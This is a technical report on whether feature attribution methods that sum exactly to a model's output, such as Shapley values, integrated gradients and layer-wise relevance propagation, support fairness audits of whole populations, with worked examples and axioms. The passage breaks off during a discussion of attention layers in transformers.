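# Do feature attributions that sum exactly to a model's output support audits of whole populations?

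## What attributions are and what an audit asks of them

Feature attribution is a technique for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. The model's inputs, called features, can be the entries on a loan application, the pixels of an X-ray or the words of a text. An attribution method gives each feature a number meant to express how much it contributed to the model's output on one particular input. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes these methods as the dominant kind of after-the-fact explanation in deployed systems. Their use for oversight is about a decade old. In 2016 Datta, Sen and Zick proposed a family of measures of how strongly each input influences a system's output, intended for transparency reports to accompany decisions on matters such as credit.

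Attributions explain one output at a time, but an auditor usually has to draw conclusions about thousands of people. The common approach is to compute attributions for everyone and average them for each feature. This seems sound because, with many methods, one person's attributions add up exactly to the difference between the model's output for that person and a baseline. How useful is that exactness to the auditor after averaging?

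### One applicant, three numbers

Suppose a lender's model estimates an applicant's risk of default from three features: late payments, the share of available credit in use, and years in the current job. The model outputs a score between 0 and 1, and a high score counts against the applicant. One applicant scores 0.7.

To divide up that score, the lender first has to choose reference inputs, also called the baseline or background, to compare the applicant with. These might be one typical customer or a sample of past applicants. If the model's average output on them is 0.5, the difference to explain is 0.2. A method might split this into +0.15 for late payments, +0.10 for credit in use and −0.05 for years in the job. The minus sign means that a long stay in the job lowered the score.

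In general form, for an applicant *x*, a reference input *x′* and a model *f* with *d* features:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Each φ is the attribution of one feature. With a set of reference inputs, the average output over the set replaces f(x′). This equation is called efficiency in work on Shapley values, completeness in work on integrated gradients, and conservation in work on relevance propagation. This report uses "sum rule" for all three. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call it the closest thing the field has to a universal target. It is still an additional requirement. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) adopts a definition in which an attribution method is any rule that takes an input and a model and returns one number per feature, and then adds completeness as a separate axiom.

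The methods compute attributions differently. Shapley values average the effect of switching a feature from its reference value to the applicant's over all possible orders of switching the features. Integrated gradients add up the model's slope along a straight line from the reference to the applicant, and relevance propagation passes the score backwards through the layers of a neural network.

### Audits of populations

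*AI auditing* (2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a specific target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. Independence means that the assessors are outside the team that built the system. A population audit assesses a model's behaviour over a whole population of people or inputs, such as all of last year's applicants, rather than in a single case, such as one disputed refusal.

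New York City requires such an audit of hiring software by law. Under the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The rules require the audit to calculate a selection rate for each category of race or ethnicity and sex. The audit must also compare these rates as ratios, according to the summary in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*. None of this requires an attribution. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) points out that an employer with a failing audit, or a candidate contesting a rejection, cannot learn from these figures which decisions and which factors produced the disparity.

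Many such audits centre on the group gap, the difference between two groups' average model outputs. If the output is a yes-or-no decision, coded 1 and 0, the gap is a difference in selection rates. If it is a score, the gap is in score points. The two gaps can differ because a decision depends only on which side of a threshold the score falls. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) reports gaps in decision rates of 0.029, 0.082 and 0.092 for three models on one dataset. With a tolerance of 0.05, only the model with the smallest gap complies. The researchers computed those gaps from the full pool of test cases, which the auditor in their experiments does not see.

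Often the auditor does not see the model either. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) formalises this situation as an exchange between an auditor and a data scientist who holds a confidential model. The auditor submits inputs one at a time, and for each one the data scientist returns the model's decision and an explanation of a type they agreed on beforehand. The paper's main results assume that the data scientist answers truthfully. The auditor must then use these explanations of single outputs to reach a finding about the model.

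### Four questions

What sort of finding? There are at least four candidates, and they call for different evidence.

An auditor who has measured a gap between groups may want to know which features account for it. If women's risk scores average 0.08 above men's, for example, the auditor may ask how much of the difference comes from late payments, credit use or other features. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, would separate measuring a gap from explaining it. They argue that where a direct measure of fairness exists, auditors should use it rather than infer fairness from explanations, though explanations might help in working out why a model is unfair. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) instead combines measuring and explaining disparities in a single framework.

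Whether the model uses a feature at all is a separate question, which can arise even when no gap is visible. Yadav and colleagues call a pair of inputs "responsive" if the two differ only in the feature of interest and the model decides them differently. The inputs might be two loan applications that differ only in the home zip code, which may stand in for race. The model is sensitive to the feature if at least one responsive pair exists anywhere among the possible inputs, so the definition does not involve an average. An auditor can search for such a pair by trying random ones. If one pair in a hundred is responsive, about 300 tries will find at least one with 95 per cent probability.

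American credit law now treats a model's use of a protected attribute, such as sex or race, differently from gaps in outcomes between groups. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule under which it will no longer use disparate impact, the statistical test for unintended bias, in enforcing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule kept the ban on disparate treatment, so a lender still may not base a refusal on a protected attribute. An auditor working to that standard cares more about whether the model uses such an attribute than about gaps in outcomes. Under New York's hiring rules, an auditor has to report selection rates whatever the model uses.

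Another question is what would happen if a feature's value changed. The answer depends on the person and the new value, and it can differ from the feature's attribution even when the sum rule holds. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs an example based on the notices in which American creditors must state their principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo had proposed choosing those reasons by Shapley value, with an approved applicant as the reference. In the example, a short credit history and high credit use raise the applicant's score by 4 (on a log-odds scale), but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values give 2 to each of the paired factors, so the four attributions sum to the correct total of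 9.5, and a notice limited to two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use entry alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. Conversely, if two factors are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, changing only one does nothing, so a measure of single changes would attribute the penalty to neither.

The remaining question is why the groups differ in the world. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial for software that computes Shapley attributions, illustrates the problem with simulated loan applicants. The simulation under-reports women's incomes, so the model rates women as riskier, and the attributions assign the disparity to reported income. The attributions would be the same if women actually earned less, and the tutorial acknowledges that they don't distinguish a reporting error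 from a real difference. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) notes that splitting a disparity among features also ignores any causal relations between them. It describes an alternative that splits the disparity among causal paths from the sensitive attribute to the outcome.

### Faithfulness relative to a question

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution correctly describes how the model behaves. This definition is incomplete without a stated question about that behaviour. Shanklin and colleagues observe that one can read the same list of attributions as a forecast of how the score would move under changes, as a ranking of features, or only as a selection of the top few. Each reading has its own tests, and the tests conflict because they check different claims. The sufficiency test keeps only the features named in the explanation and checks that the score holds up, while the comprehensiveness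 test deletes those features and checks that the score falls. When either of two factors triggers the penalty, an explanation that names just one of them does well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines the faithfulness of an attribution with respect to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. The attribution's scores must predict the observed effects of those interventions to within the tolerance, and the model's training must have covered the kind of altered input on which the interventions rely. An attribution that is faithful for one family of interventions may therefore not be faithful for another.

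*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports measurements on 116 internal features of a language model. The experimenters steered each feature and compared the effect with its attribution. With a linear predictor, Shapley attributions had a modest but statistically significant correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects. Their correlation with the direction of the effects was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the predictor's own weights correlated with direction at 0.41. So the attributions were of some use for identifying which features matter most, but didn't help identify the direction of each feature's effect.

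Sarpong and Commey also list a much weaker definition of faithfulness, under which an attribution need only sum to the output difference. Methods that obey the sum rule satisfy this definition trivially.

### The argument from exact sums

The case for averaging attributions in an audit has four premises.

1. Each person's attributions sum exactly to the difference between that person's output and the reference output.
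2. Exact sums survive averaging, so the average attributions of a group sum exactly to the group's average output minus the reference output.
3. A feature's average attribution is therefore its share of the aggregate; for a group gap, the share is the difference between the feature's averages in the two groups.
4. That share tells the auditor how the model uses the feature.

The invented lender shows the steps in numbers.

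| | One applicant | Women, average | Men, average | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +0.15 | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.06 |
| Credit in use | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Years in job | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Sum of attributions | +0.20 | +0.12 | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| Model output (reference 0.50) | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.54 | +0.08 |

Both groups have the same reference output, so it drops out of the subtraction and the last column sums to the group gap. These averages keep the signs of the attributions, so positive and negative values can cancel. Many tools rank features by mean absolute attribution, which removes the signs before averaging, and the resulting figures need not sum to any value in the table.

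An auditor can check premises 1 and 2 by arithmetic. Premise 3 names one term in a sum. Premise 4 turns that name into a claim about the model's behaviour, which can be positive or negative. The positive form is that late payments have a large share, so the model's handling of them drives the gap. The negative form is that years in the job have a share near zero, so the model hardly uses them. Bordt and colleagues list a version of the negative form as a common misreading of explanations for single predictions, in which people take a zero attribution to mean that the feature is irrelevant.

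Attributions appeal to auditors because they come in the same units as the model's output, which is where the SHAP tutorial starts. The 0.06 in the table is 0.06 of predicted default risk, so it can be compared directly with the gap of 0.08. Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022), in *FairCanary*, want a bias metric to have the units of the model's scores for much the same reason. Such a metric gives people an idea of the extent of a problem before anyone has picked a threshold. Averaging also takes little computation, since a company that already explains every prediction has the attributions on file. The monitoring system in *FairCanary* reuses them to explain disparities, which made it about ten times as fast as earlier work.

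Barach's hiring audit also infers faithfulness from sums, but uses a rescoring test instead of Shapley values. The method sets a candidate's protected attributes and their close proxies to the privileged group's values, rescores the candidate and records the shift. On Adult, a census dataset on incomes, the mean shift was +7.5 points for the privileged group and −8.0 for the disadvantaged one. Barach calls the shifts faithful because in aggregate they reproduce the known disparity. The exact equality behind this claim holds for a linear stand-in for the scoring model, and covers only the part of the score gap that comes from the protected features. For the deployed scorer, Barach's evidence is that each group's average shift agrees in sign and relative size with the measured difference in selection rates.

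## What the requirement to sum to the output does and does not determine

The sum rule is one equation. For the lender's applicant, it requires three attributions to add up to 0.20, and infinitely many sets of three numbers do so. Averaging over women and men separately and subtracting gives another single equation, in which three differences add up to the gap of 0.08. An auditor who knows only that a method obeys the sum rule can't tell how the method divides either total among the features.

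A deliberately crude method shows how little that is. The equal-split rule divides the output difference by the number of features, *d*, and gives every feature the same part:

φⱼ = (f(x) − f(x′)) / d

These attributions sum exactly to the output difference for every model and every applicant, and so do their group averages. Late payments, credit use and years in the job each receive a third of the lender's gap, about 0.027, however the model uses them. If the file also contains an application number that the model ignores, the rule divides the gap by four and assigns 0.02 to that number. Premises 1 and 2 of the argument from exact sums both hold here, but the shares carry no information about how the model uses any feature.

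Nobody proposes to audit lenders this way. The equal-split rule matters because it meets three of the four conditions that define Shapley values.

### Shapley's axioms

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. When the method explains a model, the features are the players. Let N be the set of all features, and let v(S) be the model's output when the features in a set S have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. Then v(∅) is the reference output, v(N) is f(x), and the Shapley value of feature *i* is

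φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The last bracket is the change in output from switching feature *i* to the applicant's value after switching the features in S. The weight in front is the fraction of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before *i*.

Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, restate the four axioms that single out this formula:

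- **Efficiency:** the attributions sum to v(N) − v(∅), which is the sum rule.
- **Symmetry:** two features that have the same effect in every combination get equal attributions.
- **Null player:** a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- **Additivity:** the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of the attributions for each.

Only one rule satisfies all four axioms, and a sketch of the proof shows what each axiom contributes. The output can be split into pieces, one for each set of features T, where a piece is the part of the output that appears only once every feature in T has its new value. Game theorists call these pieces Harsanyi dividends, and *ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name. Features outside T never affect T's piece, so the null-player axiom gives them none of it. Features inside T are interchangeable within the piece, so symmetry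 gives them equal shares, and efficiency makes those shares add up to the piece. Additivity then allows each feature's shares to be summed across all the pieces. A feature's Shapley value is therefore its own effect plus an equal share of every interaction in which it takes part.

In this proof, efficiency fixes the total to be shared, and the null-player axiom ensures that features that did not contribute to it get none of it. Shapley's original efficiency axiom did both. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, it required that if only the members of some coalition affect the payoff, their shares alone must add up to it. In machine-learning papers, efficiency covers only the sum, and a separate axiom gives null players nothing.

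The equal-split rule, which economists call the equal division value, satisfies efficiency, symmetry and additivity, and fails only the null-player axiom. Van den Brink (2007), in *Null or Nullifying Players*, replaced that axiom with one that gives nothing to a "nullifying" player, whose presence reduces the worth of any coalition to zero. He showed that equal division is the only rule that satisfies this axiom and the other three. Casajus and Huettner (2013), in *Null, nullifying, or dummifying players*, also change only the null-player axiom and characterise a third rule. Their equal surplus rule gives each player the effect it has alone and then divides the rest equally among all players.

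The credit-refusal example from Shanklin and colleagues, in which credit history and credit use matter only together, shows how much the three rules can differ. The table adds an application number that the model ignores.

| Factor | Shapley | Equal split | Equal surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| High credit use | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Delinquency | 3.0 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
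| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Application number | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Sum | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Adding the null-player axiom to the sum rule removes the last two columns but still allows methods other than Shapley values. Hiraki and colleagues' method averages the effects of switching a feature first and switching it last, then shares any remainder equally among the features for which at least one of those effects is not zero. With 20 features, this takes 42 model evaluations per applicant, while exact Shapley values take more than a million. The method satisfies both the sum rule and the null-player axiom, and for four or more features it is the only one that satisfies a set of five axioms that includes these two.

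The method that needs less computation agrees with Shapley values in the refusal example, as it does whenever features interact only in pairs. When three or more features interact, the two can differ, and the method can give zero to a feature that the model uses if that feature matters only after some but not all of the others have changed. Hiraki and colleagues accept this to reduce computation and do not defend it as fair.

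### Integrated gradients

Shapley's theorem concerns players who are either present or absent, but credit use can take any value between its reference value and the applicant's. With continuous features like this one, infinitely many methods satisfy the four axioms, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, are one of them. The obvious way to attribute the output of a smooth model is to use its slope at the applicant's own values, but slopes can mislead. Suppose a score climbs from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. For an applicant at 2 the slope is zero, although the feature accounts for the entire score. Integrated gradients avoid this by covering the whole line from the reference:

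IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Completeness follows from the chain rule. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves along a straight line from the reference to the applicant, and the output changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the derivatives taken at that point. Integrating this rate over α gives the total change in output, f(x) − f(x′). Integrating it term by term gives the integrated gradients, so they sum to the same total. This holds for continuous models with a well-behaved slope almost everywhere, which include most neural networks.

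The proof does not require the line to be straight. Attributions along any smooth route from x′ to x sum to the same total, so completeness does not determine which route to use. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* cites a theorem by Friedman on which methods remain when they must also satisfy the null-player axiom and linearity, and depend only on the function, not on how it is programmed. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) states the result that every weighted average of such path methods is still allowed. Among single paths, only the straight line always treats symmetric features alike. Some averages of paths also do, including Shapley values, which average over the routes that change one feature at a time.

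Sundararajan and colleagues define sensitivity as the condition that if the input and the reference differ in only one feature, and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. They argue that completeness implies sensitivity, which is true if a separate axiom also holds, that unchanged features get zero. Integrated gradients satisfy this axiom because they multiply each feature's attribution by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). But a rule that always assigned the whole difference in output to the first feature in the file would be complete and would violate sensitivity whenever the only changed feature was a different one.

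### One output, many exact splits

The model f = x₁²x₂ outputs 0 at the reference (0, 0) and 1 at the input (1, 1).

Changing x₁ or x₂ alone leaves the output at 0, so whichever feature changes second gets the full 1. Shapley values average over the two possible orders, which gives each feature 1/2.

For integrated gradients, both features equal α along the line. The slope with respect to x₁ is 2x₁x₂ = 2α², which integrates to 2/3, and the slope with respect to x₂ is x₁² = α², which integrates to 1/3.

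A method that always changes x₁ first and x₂ second gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. All three splits sum to 1.

Other routes give every split between the extremes. If x₁ = t and x₂ = tᵏ as t runs from 0 to 1, then x₁ receives 2/(k + 2) and x₂ receives k/(k + 2). The straight line is the case k = 1. A large k leaves x₁ with almost nothing, and a k near zero gives it almost everything. All of these methods satisfy the null-player axiom, completeness and linearity. If one group of applicants were at (1, 1) and another at (0, 0), an auditor could assign nearly any share of the gap between their outputs to x₁, and the attributions would still sum exactly to that gap.

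Sundararajan and Najmi identify what separates Shapley values from integrated gradients. Both methods satisfy linearity, symmetry, the null-player axiom and a condition that attributions must not depend on a feature's units. Adding demand monotonicity leaves only Shapley values computed with one reference input. This axiom requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising the feature does not lower its attribution. Adding proportionality instead leaves only integrated gradients. Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero.

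Each method violates the axiom that the other satisfies. For the cube of x₁ + x₂ at (5, 1), the output is 216. Integrated gradients split it into 180 and 36, in the ratio 5 to 1, while Shapley values give 170 and 46. For the smaller of two numbers at (1, 3), integrated gradients give the whole output of 1 to x₁, the smaller number, while Shapley values give 1/2 to each. If x₁ rises from 1 to 5, the output rises to 3, but the integrated gradient of x₁ falls from 1 to 0 because x₂ is now the smaller number. The Shapley value of x₁ rises from 0.5 to 1.5. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, use the same function to compare the methods and call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

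### Models without interactions

There is a class of models for which this freedom disappears. An additive model is a sum of functions of one feature each, f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d), possibly with a constant. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a paper chiefly about what complete methods cannot reveal, define a method as linear if it attributes each feature of such a model as though that feature's function were the entire model. Completeness then leaves one possible answer:

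φⱼ = gⱼ(xⱼ) − average of gⱼ over the reference inputs

"Linear" is a stronger condition here than additivity. The equal-split rule is complete and additive, but it spreads the effect of each gⱼ over all the features. If linearity is replaced by ordinary additivity, the result also needs the null-player axiom, as a proposition in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* shows. In a model that consists of gⱼ alone, every other feature is a null player and gets zero, so completeness gives feature *j* the full change. Additivity then extends these attributions to the sum of the single-feature models.

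Suppose a lender's score is 0.30, plus 0.05 for each late payment, plus 0.40 times the square of the share of credit in use. An applicant with three late payments who uses half the available credit gets 0.15 from the late-payment term and 0.10 from the credit-use term, for a score of 0.55. If these terms average 0.05 and 0.04 over the reference inputs, subtracting those averages gives attributions of 0.10 and 0.06. Shapley values and integrated gradients averaged over the same reference inputs both give these attributions. Each feature's share of the gap between two groups' average scores is then the difference between the groups' averages for that feature's term.

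The result also limits how much methods can disagree about other models. Any difference in output from a single reference input is the sum of the effects of changing each feature alone and a remainder due to interactions. Methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and the null-player axiom must agree on the effects of each feature alone. In the refusal example, they agree on 5.5 of the 9.5 points and can differ only over the 4 that arise from credit history and credit use together. In x₁²x₂, neither feature has any effect alone, so the methods can differ over the whole output.

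### Objections to completeness

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* objects that the axioms determine too much, mainly on the basis of a theorem about smooth models. The theorem covers any method that satisfies the three axioms and does not change too much when the model changes slightly. The attributions from such a method equal the model's slope multiplied by x − x′, plus a remainder whose bound is proportional to the model's greatest curvature. The paper concludes that methods obeying the axioms have the same faults as multiplying slopes by feature values, which tends to trace edges in images. It calls completeness and the null-player condition "overly restrictive" and keeps only linearity.

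The theorem constrains attributions most tightly when a model is nearly linear, and there the attributions it requires look reasonable. The bound is much looser for a strongly curved model. The paper extends the argument to networks whose response has sharp corners by smoothing the corners slightly, but as the smoothing shrinks, the curvature at a corner grows without limit, and so does the bound. The x₁²x₂ example shows how much attributions can differ and still satisfy the axioms when interactions matter.

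The proposed replacement also has drawbacks for auditors. The paper starts with attributions for very simple models, which output 1 inside a box of feature values and 0 outside it, and builds other models from these. In its introductory version, for two features between 0 and 1, a feature's attribution is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies uniformly over its range. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), this gives 1/2 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂, which sum to 5/6, while the output is 1. More seriously, for the model f = x₂, it gives 1/2 to x₁, a feature that does not affect the output. Different starting attributions lead to different methods, but linearity alone does not rule out such results.

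A different objection is that nobody has shown why an attribution should obey these axioms at all. Critics had found the results of influence measures unintuitive, and *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) replied that their criticism took completeness for granted. Game theorists use some measures of players' power that do not satisfy completeness, and the paper cites an analysis by Straffin in which the choice between a complete and an incomplete index depends on how independent the inputs are. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) objects more generally that papers that start from axioms usually find that their own method is the only one to satisfy them, but they start from different axioms, none of which is absolutely necessary.

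Completeness and strong monotonicity single out Shapley values only when combined with symmetry, though the textbook states that the first two are enough. Sundararajan and Najmi had already refuted a similar claim made in the paper that introduced SHAP. Strong monotonicity requires that if a feature's effect is at least as large in one model as in another, whatever the values of the other features, its attribution must be at least as large too. Changing the features one at a time in a fixed order, and attributing to each the resulting change in output, satisfies completeness and strong monotonicity, yet for x₁x₂x₃ it attributes the entire output to the last feature.

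It is also easy to define scores that sum to a prescribed total. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) scores features by the minimal sets of facts that suffice for a decision. In its example, a lender approves anyone over 20 who is borrowing for education, anyone with a credit score above 700 and anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets every condition has three such sets: age with purpose, credit score, and bank balance. One index counts the sets that contain a feature, so all four features get 1. Another gives smaller sets more weight, so age and purpose get 1/2 each while credit score and balance get 1 each. The first index's scores sum to 4 and the second's to 3, as each index's own efficiency axiom requires. If the reference applicant meets none of the conditions, Shapley values give 1/12 each to age and purpose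 and 5/12 each to credit score and balance, which sum to the difference of 1 between the two applicants' outputs.

That last total differs from the others in its meaning. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defends completeness because it makes the size and sign of an attribution meaningful, and Sundararajan and colleagues find it clearly desirable when people use a score as a number, as in setting insurance premiums. An auditor dividing up a gap in average scores also uses scores as numbers, but one who only wants to know whether the model uses a feature has less need of a common total.

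Sarpong and Commey defend axioms because they make methods comparable. The completeness of integrated gradients is a theorem, so it holds on every dataset and needs no new experiment. When two methods disagree, comparing their axioms shows where they differ, and the question of which is correct becomes a choice about how to model the problem. For example, Biccari and colleagues show that Shapley's axioms require explaining each output of a multi-output model separately, so any method that mixes outputs violates at least one axiom.

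The comparison between Shapley values and integrated gradients supports this defence, since it traces their disagreement to one axiom on each side. Both methods produce attributions that sum to the output, so the auditor has to choose between them for reasons specific to the case. If a lender's score depends only on an applicant's total debt, it is natural to split the attribution between card debt and other loans in proportion to the amounts owed, which favours integrated gradients. If the auditor wants to compare applicants, and late payments can only raise the score, it would be awkward for someone with more late payments to get a smaller attribution for them. That favours Shapley values.

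## Conservation of relevance in neural networks and language models

Shapley values and integrated gradients need only a model's outputs or slopes, whereas layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses the internal layers of a neural network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to show which pixels led to an image classifier's decision. The method passes the output back to the pixels as a quantity called relevance. Conservation in LRP is stricter than the sum rule alone because the relevances in every layer, not just those of the pixels, must add up to the output. LRP has no reference input, and its reference output is zero, which in this set-up marks the classifier's decision boundary.

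### From one layer to the next

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Neuron *j* multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢⱼ, adds up the products and a constant bⱼ, called the bias, and applies an activation function to the result:

zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ,  zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ,  output = g(zⱼ)

If relevance Rⱼ has reached the neuron, the basic rule divides it among the inputs in proportion to their contributions:

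Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

An input's relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives from each neuron it feeds. The same step then repeats one layer down. If the bias is zero, the fractions zᵢⱼ/zⱼ sum to 1, so the total relevance stays the same.

Suppose a neuron with two contributions, 2 and −1.9, receives relevance 1. The contributions sum to 0.1, so the basic rule returns 20 and −19. These values sum to 1, as they should, but they are very large and unstable. If the second contribution were −1.95, the rule would return 40 and −39.

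The usual remedy is a stabiliser, a small number ε added to the denominator to keep it away from zero. With ε = 0.1 the denominator doubles to 0.2, and the rule returns 10 and −9.5, which sum to 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost. The loss is large only where contributions nearly cancel. A neuron with contributions of 2 and 1 would keep 97 per cent. Stabilisers can be larger in practice. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, used ε = 1 in its classification layer. With that value, the original example neuron would pass on only 9 per cent of its relevance.

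Bach and colleagues also give a rule that avoids the loss by handling positive and negative contributions separately. It distributes a share α of the relevance among the positive contributions and a share β among the negative ones, with α + β = 1. The user chooses α and β.

| Rule | Input contributing 2 | Input contributing −1.9 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 20 | −19 | 1 |
| Stabiliser ε = 0.1 | 10 | −9.5 | 0.5 |
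| Stabiliser ε = 1 | 1.8 | −1.7 | 0.09 |
| α = 2, β = −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| α = β = ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The scores in the last row conserve relevance exactly, but the input that lowered the neuron's output gets the same positive score as the input that raised it. Bach and colleagues warn that many different attributions can satisfy conservation, and that one that does may not be meaningful. In their counterexample, a conserving rule distributes a linear classifier's output among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. Every input then appears to support the decision, including those that counted against it.

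### Biases take a share

The bias is part of zⱼ but does not come from any input. If the example neuron had a bias of 0.1, its inputs would receive 10 and −9.5, and the bias would absorb the remaining 0.5, as the stabiliser did.

There are several ways to account for this. Bach and colleagues allow the missing relevance to be spread over the inputs. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, concede that absorption "technically violates" conservation, but prefer to treat each bias as an extra neuron so that its relevance is still counted. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) omits the bias term, on the grounds that it carries no information specific to the input and can be treated as a constant.

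When an audit subtracts one group's average from another's, the bias's share cancels in a linear model because it is the same for everyone. In a network with even one activation function, it may not cancel. Suppose a score depends on a single feature x and equals x + 1, or zero if that is negative. One applicant has x = 1 and scores 2, and another has x = −2 and scores 0. For the first applicant, the basic rule gives 1 to the feature and 1 to the bias. For the second, there is no relevance to distribute. The differences in attribution sum exactly to the gap of 2, but half of it is attributed to the bias, even though the bias is the same for both applicants and only the feature differs.

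Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, argue that the biases inside a network cannot be combined into one constant and so cannot be left out. They count both explicit constants and implicit biases, such as the running averages that some networks use to rescale their signals. They observe that the implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones in practical networks.

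### Completeness against weak dependence

Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that complete attributions cannot have another attractive property, which they call weak dependence on the input. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, which means they divide the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region the output is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Attributions depend weakly on the input if they are the same everywhere within a region, though they may differ between regions. The model's slope has this property, and an auditor can use it to see what a small change in each feature would do.

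Attributions that sum to the output cannot stay fixed within a region where the model is linear, because the output changes there. Srinivas and Fleuret's theorem extends this result to a looser kind of completeness, which requires only that the output can be recovered from the attributions and the input together. Their proof counts parameters. With D features, a region has D weights and one constant, but an attribution method returns only D numbers. Two different models of the region can therefore receive the same attributions, and nobody could recover both models' outputs from them. This step assumes a well-behaved method, such as one whose attributions vary continuously with the weights. The theorem has exceptions, notably networks without biases and models that are linear throughout.

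The example has two features, x₁ and x₂. The output is x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and zero otherwise. The table gives the integrated gradients from a reference of (0, 0) for three inputs with both features above 1.

| Input | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 | 16 |

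At all three inputs, the output responds three times as strongly to x₁ as to x₂. Yet the attribution to x₂ is larger than that to x₁ at the first input, equal at the second and smaller at the third. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive. It is less so if the attributions are meant to explain the whole change in output from the reference, since every path to these inputs starts in the region where x₂ counts for more. If these three inputs were a population, the average attributions would be 5.5 and 4.5, summing exactly to the average output of 10. An auditor who read these averages as a measure of the model's sensitivity would conclude that the two features matter about equally, even though the output responds three times as strongly to x₁ for every member of the population.

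As a solution, Srinivas and Fleuret propose attributing part of the output to the biases as well as to the features. The resulting attributions are both complete and weakly dependent, but they leave the auditor with shares of the output that belong to no feature.

### Attention and normalisation

Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Transformers contain two kinds of layer that the original rules were not designed to handle.

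In an attention layer, each token's new representation is a weighted average of the representations of the tokens around it. The weights also depend on the tokens, because a function called softmax computes them from matching scores between tokens and makes them sum to 1. A token therefore influences the result through both its content and the weights. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) analyses gradient × input, a method that multiplies each input by the slope of the model's output with respect to that input, and that can be written as a propagation rule. For a plain product *pq*, the method attributes *pq* to each factor, so the attributions sum to twice the output. In attention layers, the total can be too high or too low, by an amount that depends on how the matching scores and the tokens' contents vary together.

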